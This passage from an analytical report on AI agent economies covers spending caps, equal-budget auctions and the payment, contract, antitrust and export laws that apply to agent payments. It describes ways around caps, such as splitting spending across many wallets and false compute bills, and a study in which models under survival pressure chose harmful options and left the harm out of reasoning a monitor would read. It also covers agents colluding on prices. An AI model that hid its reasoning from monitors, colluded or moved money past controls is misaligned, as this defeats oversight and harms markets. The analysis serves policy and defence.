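Baxi also claims to prove that the economy never becomes less safe as it grows, but the proof has a gap. Baxi measures safety as the average robustness of all agents, weighted by their possible penalties. Suppose the only agent has a robustness of 0.9 and possible penalties of $100. If a newcomer joins with a robustness of 0.5 and the same possible penalties, the average falls to 0.7. The newcomer's tier limits the damage it can do, but the economy is less safe by Baxi's measure.

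Baxi has used the three tests on between seven and nine models each, and reports that the results are only weakly related to performance on standard benchmarks. Nobody has yet tried the budget system in a simulation or a pilot. Baxi leaves enforcement for later, though one suggestion is that agents deposit GPU-hours or model credits and lose them if they break a contract. The system covers only tasks whose results a machine can verify, which would exclude a lot of ordinary work, probably including the summary of a port tariff.

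### Two ways around the limits

The following two cases are illustrations, not reported incidents.

If a marketplace lets each wallet spend at most $100 a day, an operator with 1,000 wallets can spend $100,000 a day without any wallet breaking the rule. This resembles using relatives' quotas to exchange more currency than one person is allowed, except that software can create a new wallet at almost no cost.

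The marketplace could apply the $100 limit to the operator instead. Each wallet could then spend an average of 10 cents a day, enough for 25 summaries at 0.4 cents. But the marketplace would have to know which wallets belong to the same operator. AESP's shared budget covers only sub-agents that the owner has registered. Baxi's system sets a separate ceiling for every certified agent, so 1,000 certified agents would have 1,000 ceilings. Tracing who funded the wallets would reveal only some of those with a common operator. An exchange that checks its customers' identities could more easily enforce one limit per customer, at least on the money that passes through it.

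In the other case, the rules let agents pay outside suppliers for computing but not send money out for any other purpose. An agent pays for 10,000 tokens and receives 1,000. At $4 per million tokens, it has paid 4 cents for 0.4 cents' worth of computing, and the other 3.6 cents have left the agents' economy falsely recorded as payment for computing. If the same operator controls both the agent and the supplier, nobody will complain about the missing tokens.

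With a cap of $100 a day, the agent can make 2,500 of these purchases and move out $90. An operator with 1,000 such agents can move out $90,000 a day.

The false bill works like the importer's invoice for $1 million. Comparing prices would not expose it, because the price per token is normal and only the quantity is false. An audit of token counts might expose it, if someone other than the two agents required one. Misstating the quantity can also get around a limit on inflow. If a supplier bills for 1,000 tokens and delivers 10,000, the buyer receives 9,000 tokens that the records do not show.

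### The case against tight controls

The most immediate objection is that controls prevent useful trade. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends one minute on each payment, a review costs 50 cents, or 125 times the price of a 0.4-cent summary. Buyers would give up many worthwhile purchases. An overseer can reduce this cost by checking only larger conversions into dollars, each of which covers thousands of sales. But the overseer then loses the chance to stop a bad purchase inside the agents' economy.

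Tight budgets may also affect how agents behave. *MemeEconomy* (2026) describes a simulated market in which agents invest in internet memes. When the researchers framed the situation as economic survival, every model they tested chose harmful memes more often. Leading models acknowledged the harm before choosing such memes under low pressure, but tended to leave that acknowledgement out of their reasoning under high pressure, so a monitor that reads the reasoning would have found less to flag.

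The experiment tested the effect of how researchers described the stakes, not the effect of a real cap. An operator can probably avoid some of the problem by having the wallet enforce the limit and not telling the agent that it must earn money or cease to exist. Conway's Automaton, by contrast, makes that threat part of its definition.

Controls also give power to whoever runs them. A company that operates both a marketplace and its own selling agents could set low caps for its competitors. Baxi considers three ways of deciding the thresholds for each tier and finds a weakness in each. If a central authority set the thresholds, powerful participants might gain influence over it. If participants voted, groups of agents could vote for lower standards. If a formula adjusted the thresholds to match the agents' scores, agents would aim for high scores instead of the qualities the tests are meant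 to measure.

One response is to bar whoever sets a cap from selling in the market, and to publish the rules and every refusal. This makes abuse easier to notice but does not remove the power to commit it. For example, if Circle blocks an agent's address, the agent's operator can complain, but the money stays frozen in the meantime.

The hardest objection to answer is that operators can move to open networks, where no company can enforce a cap. Qu and colleagues argue that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". An agent can rent from several hosting companies in different countries and pay with coins that no issuer can freeze. Someone who releases such an agent as an experiment or to commit crimes may not care about the rules.

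Having fewer such agents would still be an improvement. Controls at large exchanges and hosting companies would catch agents whose owners have forgotten them, and would raise costs for the rest. A self-funding agent has to cover its costs, so even a modest rise in the price of anonymous hosting could make some agents run at a loss. If the server in the opening example cost $2 a day instead of $1, the agent would have to sell 2,000 summaries a day at 0.5 cents each instead of 1,000.

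Qu and colleagues reply that a few agents can do great damage if they are hard to shut down, as early computer viruses and networks of hijacked machines did. They favour measures that act on the agents' surroundings, such as watching for unusual patterns of server rental, adding costs for fully automated participants and requiring proof of a human in sensitive places. Like caps, these measures work only where someone applies them. Tomašev and colleagues consider a stronger step, a legal ban on transactions with unregistered agents. That could make honest sellers refuse such an agent's money even on an open network, but they would need a reliable way to tell whether they were dealing with an agent.

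### Equal budgets and auctions

Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents equal starting budgets, which a designer could do instead of capping each agent's wealth. They take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who used an imaginary auction to define a fair distribution.

Suppose the market analyst and a student each receive 100 credits. Their agents bid for an hour of processor time and for access to a shipping database. The analyst's agent bids 20 for the processor and 80 for the database, while the student's agent bids 70 and 30. If winners pay what they bid, the analyst gets the database and has 20 credits left, and the student gets the processor and has 30 left.

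Under Dworkin's test, a division is fair if nobody would rather have someone else's result. If the bids reflect what each item is worth to the bidder, the analyst values their own result (the database and 20 credits) at 100 and the student's (processor time and 30 credits) at 50. The student values their own result at 100 and the analyst's at 50, so neither would swap.

Agents could also pay each other to give way. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, two agents want to book the same holiday accommodation. One gives it up in return for credits, which it can later spend on something that matters more to its user. Very high bids might need the user's approval.

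The scheme would not make outcomes equal, because better agents may get more for the same budget, as Claude Opus did in Anthropic's staff market. People who have no agent, or do not want one to bid for them, would need another way to have their interests counted.

Equal budgets would also give operators a strong reason to invent users, because each one would bring another 100 credits. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest requiring proof that each allowance belongs to a different person. One existing system has people vouch for each other, and another scans irises. Such a check would also stop someone from claiming 1,000 personal spending limits for 1,000 wallets, but people would have to give up some privacy. Companies could not pass this check, so their agents would need a separate rule.

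The budgets also stay equal only if people cannot freely trade credits for money. Otherwise, a wealthy user would buy other people's allowances before the auction, and the bids would again depend on who had the most dollars.

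## Which laws already apply to payments between agents

The laws that apply to a compute credit also depend partly on whether people can trade it for money. American and European payment laws have no category for compute credits, so a vendor has to compare its credits with the forms of money those laws describe.

### When a compute credit counts as money

Suppose a model provider sells a translation agent's operator $100 of credits. The credits buy only the provider's own models, and nobody can transfer them. In the United States, the closest category is prepaid access, meaning funds that someone has paid in advance and can later retrieve or transfer electronically. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) regulates businesses that provide prepaid access, but it exempts "closed loop" balances, which buy goods or services only from a defined merchant or set of locations,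 if a customer's card or account cannot hold more than $2,000 on any day.

An operator with thousands of agents could easily prepay more than that. The provider might then argue that the operator has bought a service in advance and isn't storing funds. That argument is stronger for credits stated in tokens than for credits stated in dollars.

If agents could pay each other with the credits, FinCEN's guidance on convertible virtual currency would matter more. The term covers a medium of exchange that has an equivalent value in official money or substitutes for it. A business that issues and redeems such a currency, or exchanges it for other money, is normally a money transmitter. Even a small money transmitter must register with FinCEN, run an anti-money-laundering programme and report suspicious transactions. Anyone who only spends the currency on their own purchases is a "user" and has none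 of these duties.

Since 2013, FinCEN has held that prepaid access involves only real currencies. A vendor that made its credits transferable could therefore lose the $2,000 exemption and become a money transmitter, even if it sold no more credits than before.

The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of July 2025, covers fewer designs. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a payment stablecoin is a digital asset for payment or settlement that its issuer must redeem for a fixed monetary value. Digital assets exist on a cryptographically secured shared ledger, so a balance in a vendor's private database does not qualify. A coin that entitles its holder to ten million tokens doesn't seem to qualify either, because the issuer owes computing rather than money. The index-linked ClawCoin redeems for dollars, but not for a fixed number of them. Its issuer would probably still be a money transmitter,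 and might also be subject to securities or commodities law.

The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027, the same day as the final rule from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks (*OCC Finalizes Rule to Implement GENIUS Act on Payment Stablecoins*, 2026). The Act was due to take effect 18 months after its enactment on 18 July 2025 or 120 days after the main federal regulators issue final rules, whichever comes first (OCC, 2026). The OCC issued its rule on 21 October 2026, so the 120 days would end later, on 18 February 2027. The rule sets standards for reserves, redemption and audits, but leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking with the Treasury (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026).

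In the European Union, electronic money is stored monetary value that somebody other than its issuer accepts as payment, so a credit that only the issuer accepts is not e-money. If other companies accept it, the issuer may need a licence and must let holders redeem their balance at face value at any time. Balances that work only in a limited network or buy only a very limited range of goods or services are exempt, though issuers must notify the authorities once these payments exceed €1 million in 12 months. Model calls alone might count as a limited range, but a mix of model calls, data, storage and translations from hundreds of sellers probably would not.

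The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) covers transferable coins on a blockchain and sorts them by what they promise.

| Design | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Credit that only its issuer accepts and nobody can transfer | Closed-loop prepaid access, exempt up to $2,000 | Neither e-money nor a crypto-asset |
| Dollar credit that many companies accept | Prepaid access without the closed-loop exemption | E-money, unless the limited-network exception applies |
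| Transferable coin for the issuer's own computing | Probably convertible virtual currency, if agents use it as money | Utility token |
| Dollar stablecoin | Payment stablecoin | E-money token |
| Index-linked coin | Probably convertible virtual currency | Probably an asset-referenced token |

### Why checks based on value miss tiny payments

Under the US "travel rule", banks and money transmitters must record who sent and who received any transfer of $3,000 or more, and pass that information on to the next institution. The rule applies to single transfers, so an agent that pays 0.4 cents for each document summary would never trigger it. Even buying 1,000 summaries a day, the agent would need more than two years to spend $3,000 in total.

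An operator with 1,000 such agents moves $4,000 a day, or almost $1.5 million a year, without any payment exceeding half a cent. Lowering the threshold would hardly help, because even the $250 that FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed for international transfers in 2020 is the price of 62,500 summaries.

Some duties do depend on totals. A money transmitter must report suspicious transactions that together come to $2,000 or more, the price of 500,000 summaries. But the transmitter has to notice that the payments belong together, and the operator can spread them over many wallets. US law also prohibits splitting a payment to avoid a report. A violation is easier to prove against someone who makes ten cash deposits of $9,000 than against an agent paying the normal price of a summary.

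There may also be no regulated company between the payer and the payee. In FinCEN's view, someone who pays for their own purchases from their own wallet is not a money transmitter, and neither is a company that supplies only software or communications. An x402 facilitator that submits signed payments but never controls the money could argue that it supplies only software or communications. A facilitator that collects funds and pays them out later would have a weaker case.

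Stablecoin issuers are regulated, but they deal directly with only some of the people who hold their coins. Sanneh (2026), in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*, reports that FinCEN and the banking regulators proposed in June 2026 to limit identity checks to an issuer's direct customers. The agencies provisionally rejected a "global" duty to check other holders because they considered it unfeasible. An issuer would identify an operator who buys or redeems coins from it, but not operators whose wallets the coins pass through in between.

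The EU has dropped the minimum, so since 30 December 2024 crypto companies there must send information about the payer and the recipient with every transfer. For transfers above €1,000 to or from a private wallet, they must also check whether their customer controls that wallet. Neither rule covers a payment between two private wallets with no crypto company involved.

Under MiCA, an issuer must stop issuing a dollar stablecoin if purchases made with it in a single currency area exceed both one million a day and €200 million a day in total value. Agents could easily make more than a million purchases a day, but a million summaries cost only $4,000, so the total value would be far below €200 million.

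Financial regulators have begun to discuss agents, mostly as a risk. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that autonomous trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warned in December 2025 that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users intended, and make decisions that are hard to trace. In January 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a review of AI in retail finance that included agents acting for consumers. None of these documents set a rule for streams of payments worth less than a cent.

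### Who is bound when software contracts with software

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot owe money or be sued. Its contracts can still bind the people and companies behind it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act gives such contracts similar protection, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

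These laws were written long before language models, but they define an electronic agent broadly enough to include them, as a program that acts or responds without a person's review. It is harder to determine whom the agent's contract binds. The contract binds the research agent's operator if the operator buys summaries on its own account and sells the analyst a finished report, but it binds the analyst if the operator buys as the analyst's representative. The operator's terms of service may settle which case applies, and signed delegation records can help prove what the agent had authority to buy.

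Further down the chain, each supplier normally has a contract only with its own customer. An analyst who receives a bad translation would complain to the research agent's operator, who would complain to the next company. No one is likely to go to court over a one-dollar purchase.

In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld contracts in which a trading program had sold ether at about 250 times the market price. The program, run by B2C2, made the sales in 2017 because of a fault on the Quoine cryptocurrency exchange. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because one party had made a mistake and the other had known about it. The court considered what B2C2's programmer had known, mainly when writing the program, and rejected the argument.

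That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules. When a language model sets a price, no programmer wrote the rule that produced it, so a court would have to decide whose knowledge counts. The court might consider what was known by the operator who wrote the agent's instructions or by whoever was supposed to monitor the agent.

The United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) treats an automated system's actions, by default, as those of the person who uses it. But the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If the research agent agreed to pay $4 for a 0.4-cent summary, the seller might be unable to enforce the price. The model law has legal force only in countries that enact it.

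### Who bears the loss

The law treats unauthorised payments very differently from foolish ones, though the two can look the same on a blockchain. Under Regulation E, a US consumer who promptly reports a stolen bank card or password loses at most $50, and one who reports it later usually loses at most $500. This protection generally doesn't cover payments by someone the consumer gave access to, until the consumer tells the bank to stop them. A bank could argue that a consumer who gave an agent their login accepted this risk. But Regulation E refers to a "person" with access, so it is unclear how the exception applies to software, especially software an attacker has hijacked.

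Businesses have less protection. If a company and its bank have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the company usually bears the loss from a fraudulent transfer. An operator who lets an agent hold the credentials would find it hard to recover such a loss from the bank.

Someone who pays in stablecoins may have no bank to ask for the money back. In January 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed an interpretation that would have applied Regulation E to some consumer accounts holding digital currencies, but it withdrew the proposal that May. The payer's best hope may be that the recipient returns the money or the issuer freezes it in time.

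If the research agent buys the same summary twice, the second payment is authorised but mistaken. US state law lets an individual cancel some errors made when dealing with another party's program, but the rule covers human slips such as pressing the wrong button and doesn't extend to an agent's bad choices. The buyer might have a claim for money paid by mistake. But even 1,000 duplicate summaries cost only $4, which is too little to be worth claiming, so in practice whoever funded the wallet bears the loss unless the operator has promised to cover it.

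European law limits how long an agent can keep paying from a bank account without the owner's involvement. Banks must normally use "strong customer authentication", such as a password plus a code sent to the customer's phone. For online payments of up to €30, a bank can skip this check until the payments since the last one total €100 or number five, depending on which limit the bank uses. An agent buying summaries at 0.4 euro cents each could buy 25,000 under the €100 limit, but the five-payment limit would interrupt it after it had spent about 2 cents.

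### Why competition law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits a "contract, combination... or conspiracy" that restrains trade. EU law similarly requires an agreement or a "concerted practice" for a violation. If three sellers of summaries all raise their prices from 0.4 to 0.6 cents because each expects the others to follow, they have not necessarily broken either law. Tacit collusion like that reached by agents in simulated markets can therefore be legal even if it is harmful.

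If a seller's agent messages competing sellers' agents to propose a minimum price and they agree, the agents have fixed prices, and the proposing agent's operator would probably be responsible even without having ordered it. If the others ignore the proposal, the US Federal Trade Commission can still act against it as an invitation to collude.

A company's knowledge may matter more in Europe. In the *Eturas* case (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system capped discounts and notified travel agencies through the system. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a national court could presume that agencies that knew of the message had taken part in capping discounts, unless they distanced themselves from it. If a company's AI agent alone had read the message, the court would first have to decide whether the company knew of it.

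California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, is aimed at shared pricing software. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price. The law makes two main changes:

- It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and separately prohibits coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended price.
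- It makes lawsuits easier to start, because the plaintiff no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action by the sellers.

Three sellers whose agents run on the same language model and read each other's quotes could well be using a common pricing algorithm. That alone is not illegal, since the law still requires a conspiracy or coercion. A marketplace would face more legal risk if it suspended sellers for ignoring its recommended price of 0.6 cents. The easier pleading standard may matter most for agents, because it could let a plaintiff reach discovery and demand the sellers' logs.

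Courts have been cautious about finding antitrust violations based on shared software alone. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court found that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade merely by each licensing the same pricing program. New York's law of October 2025 is stricter on coordination through algorithms but covers only residential rents.

Other measures restrict the use of private data. The US Justice Department's proposed settlement with the software company RealPage would stop the company's software from using competitors' current private data to set rents. This limit would have little effect in an x402 market, where sellers can already see each other's quotes.

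### Export rules on remote computing

A compute credit can also be a way to use an advanced chip in another country. For years, US export law mostly did not cover this. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that providing computing through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent one abroad.

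A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold.

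Splitting the work between buildings may not avoid the rule, because data centres that share work as a single system count together. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after it receives the chips. Data centres that served such customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

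A customer's address is not enough to establish who the customer is. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers "direct or indirect access" and requires data centres to investigate direct and indirect ownership. Earlier conditions for selling certain chips to China, from January 2026, already require exporters to give BIS a list of intended remote cloud users in China and several other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

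With ordinary prepaid credits, the data centre can investigate the account holder, who is also the user. Transferable credits would separate the two. Suppose a data centre in Norway sells credits for H100 time to a reseller whose ownership it has checked:

1. The reseller's agent sells the credits to 1,000 wallets.
2. Each wallet redeems enough credits to use one H100.
3. The data centre sees 1,000 small customers, each with about 15,800 units of processing performance.
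4. All the wallets work for one Chinese company, which is using 15.8 million units, well above the threshold.

The data centre could not rely on ignorance as a defence. Under US export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a company deliberately avoids the facts. An operator that honoured credits from anonymous wallets on this scale would struggle to show that it had investigated its customers.

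It could instead check each holder's identity when they redeem a credit, or allow transfers only between holders it has already checked. Either would make the credits less useful as money between strangers. Exempting small redemptions would restore some of that usefulness but also let through all 1,000 wallets in the example.

Even a complete check of credit holders could miss the final user. An approved company's agent could redeem the credits itself, run a job for a Chinese customer and send the customer only the results. The data centre would have correctly identified the credit holder, but would need the agent's customer records to find out who had ordered the work.
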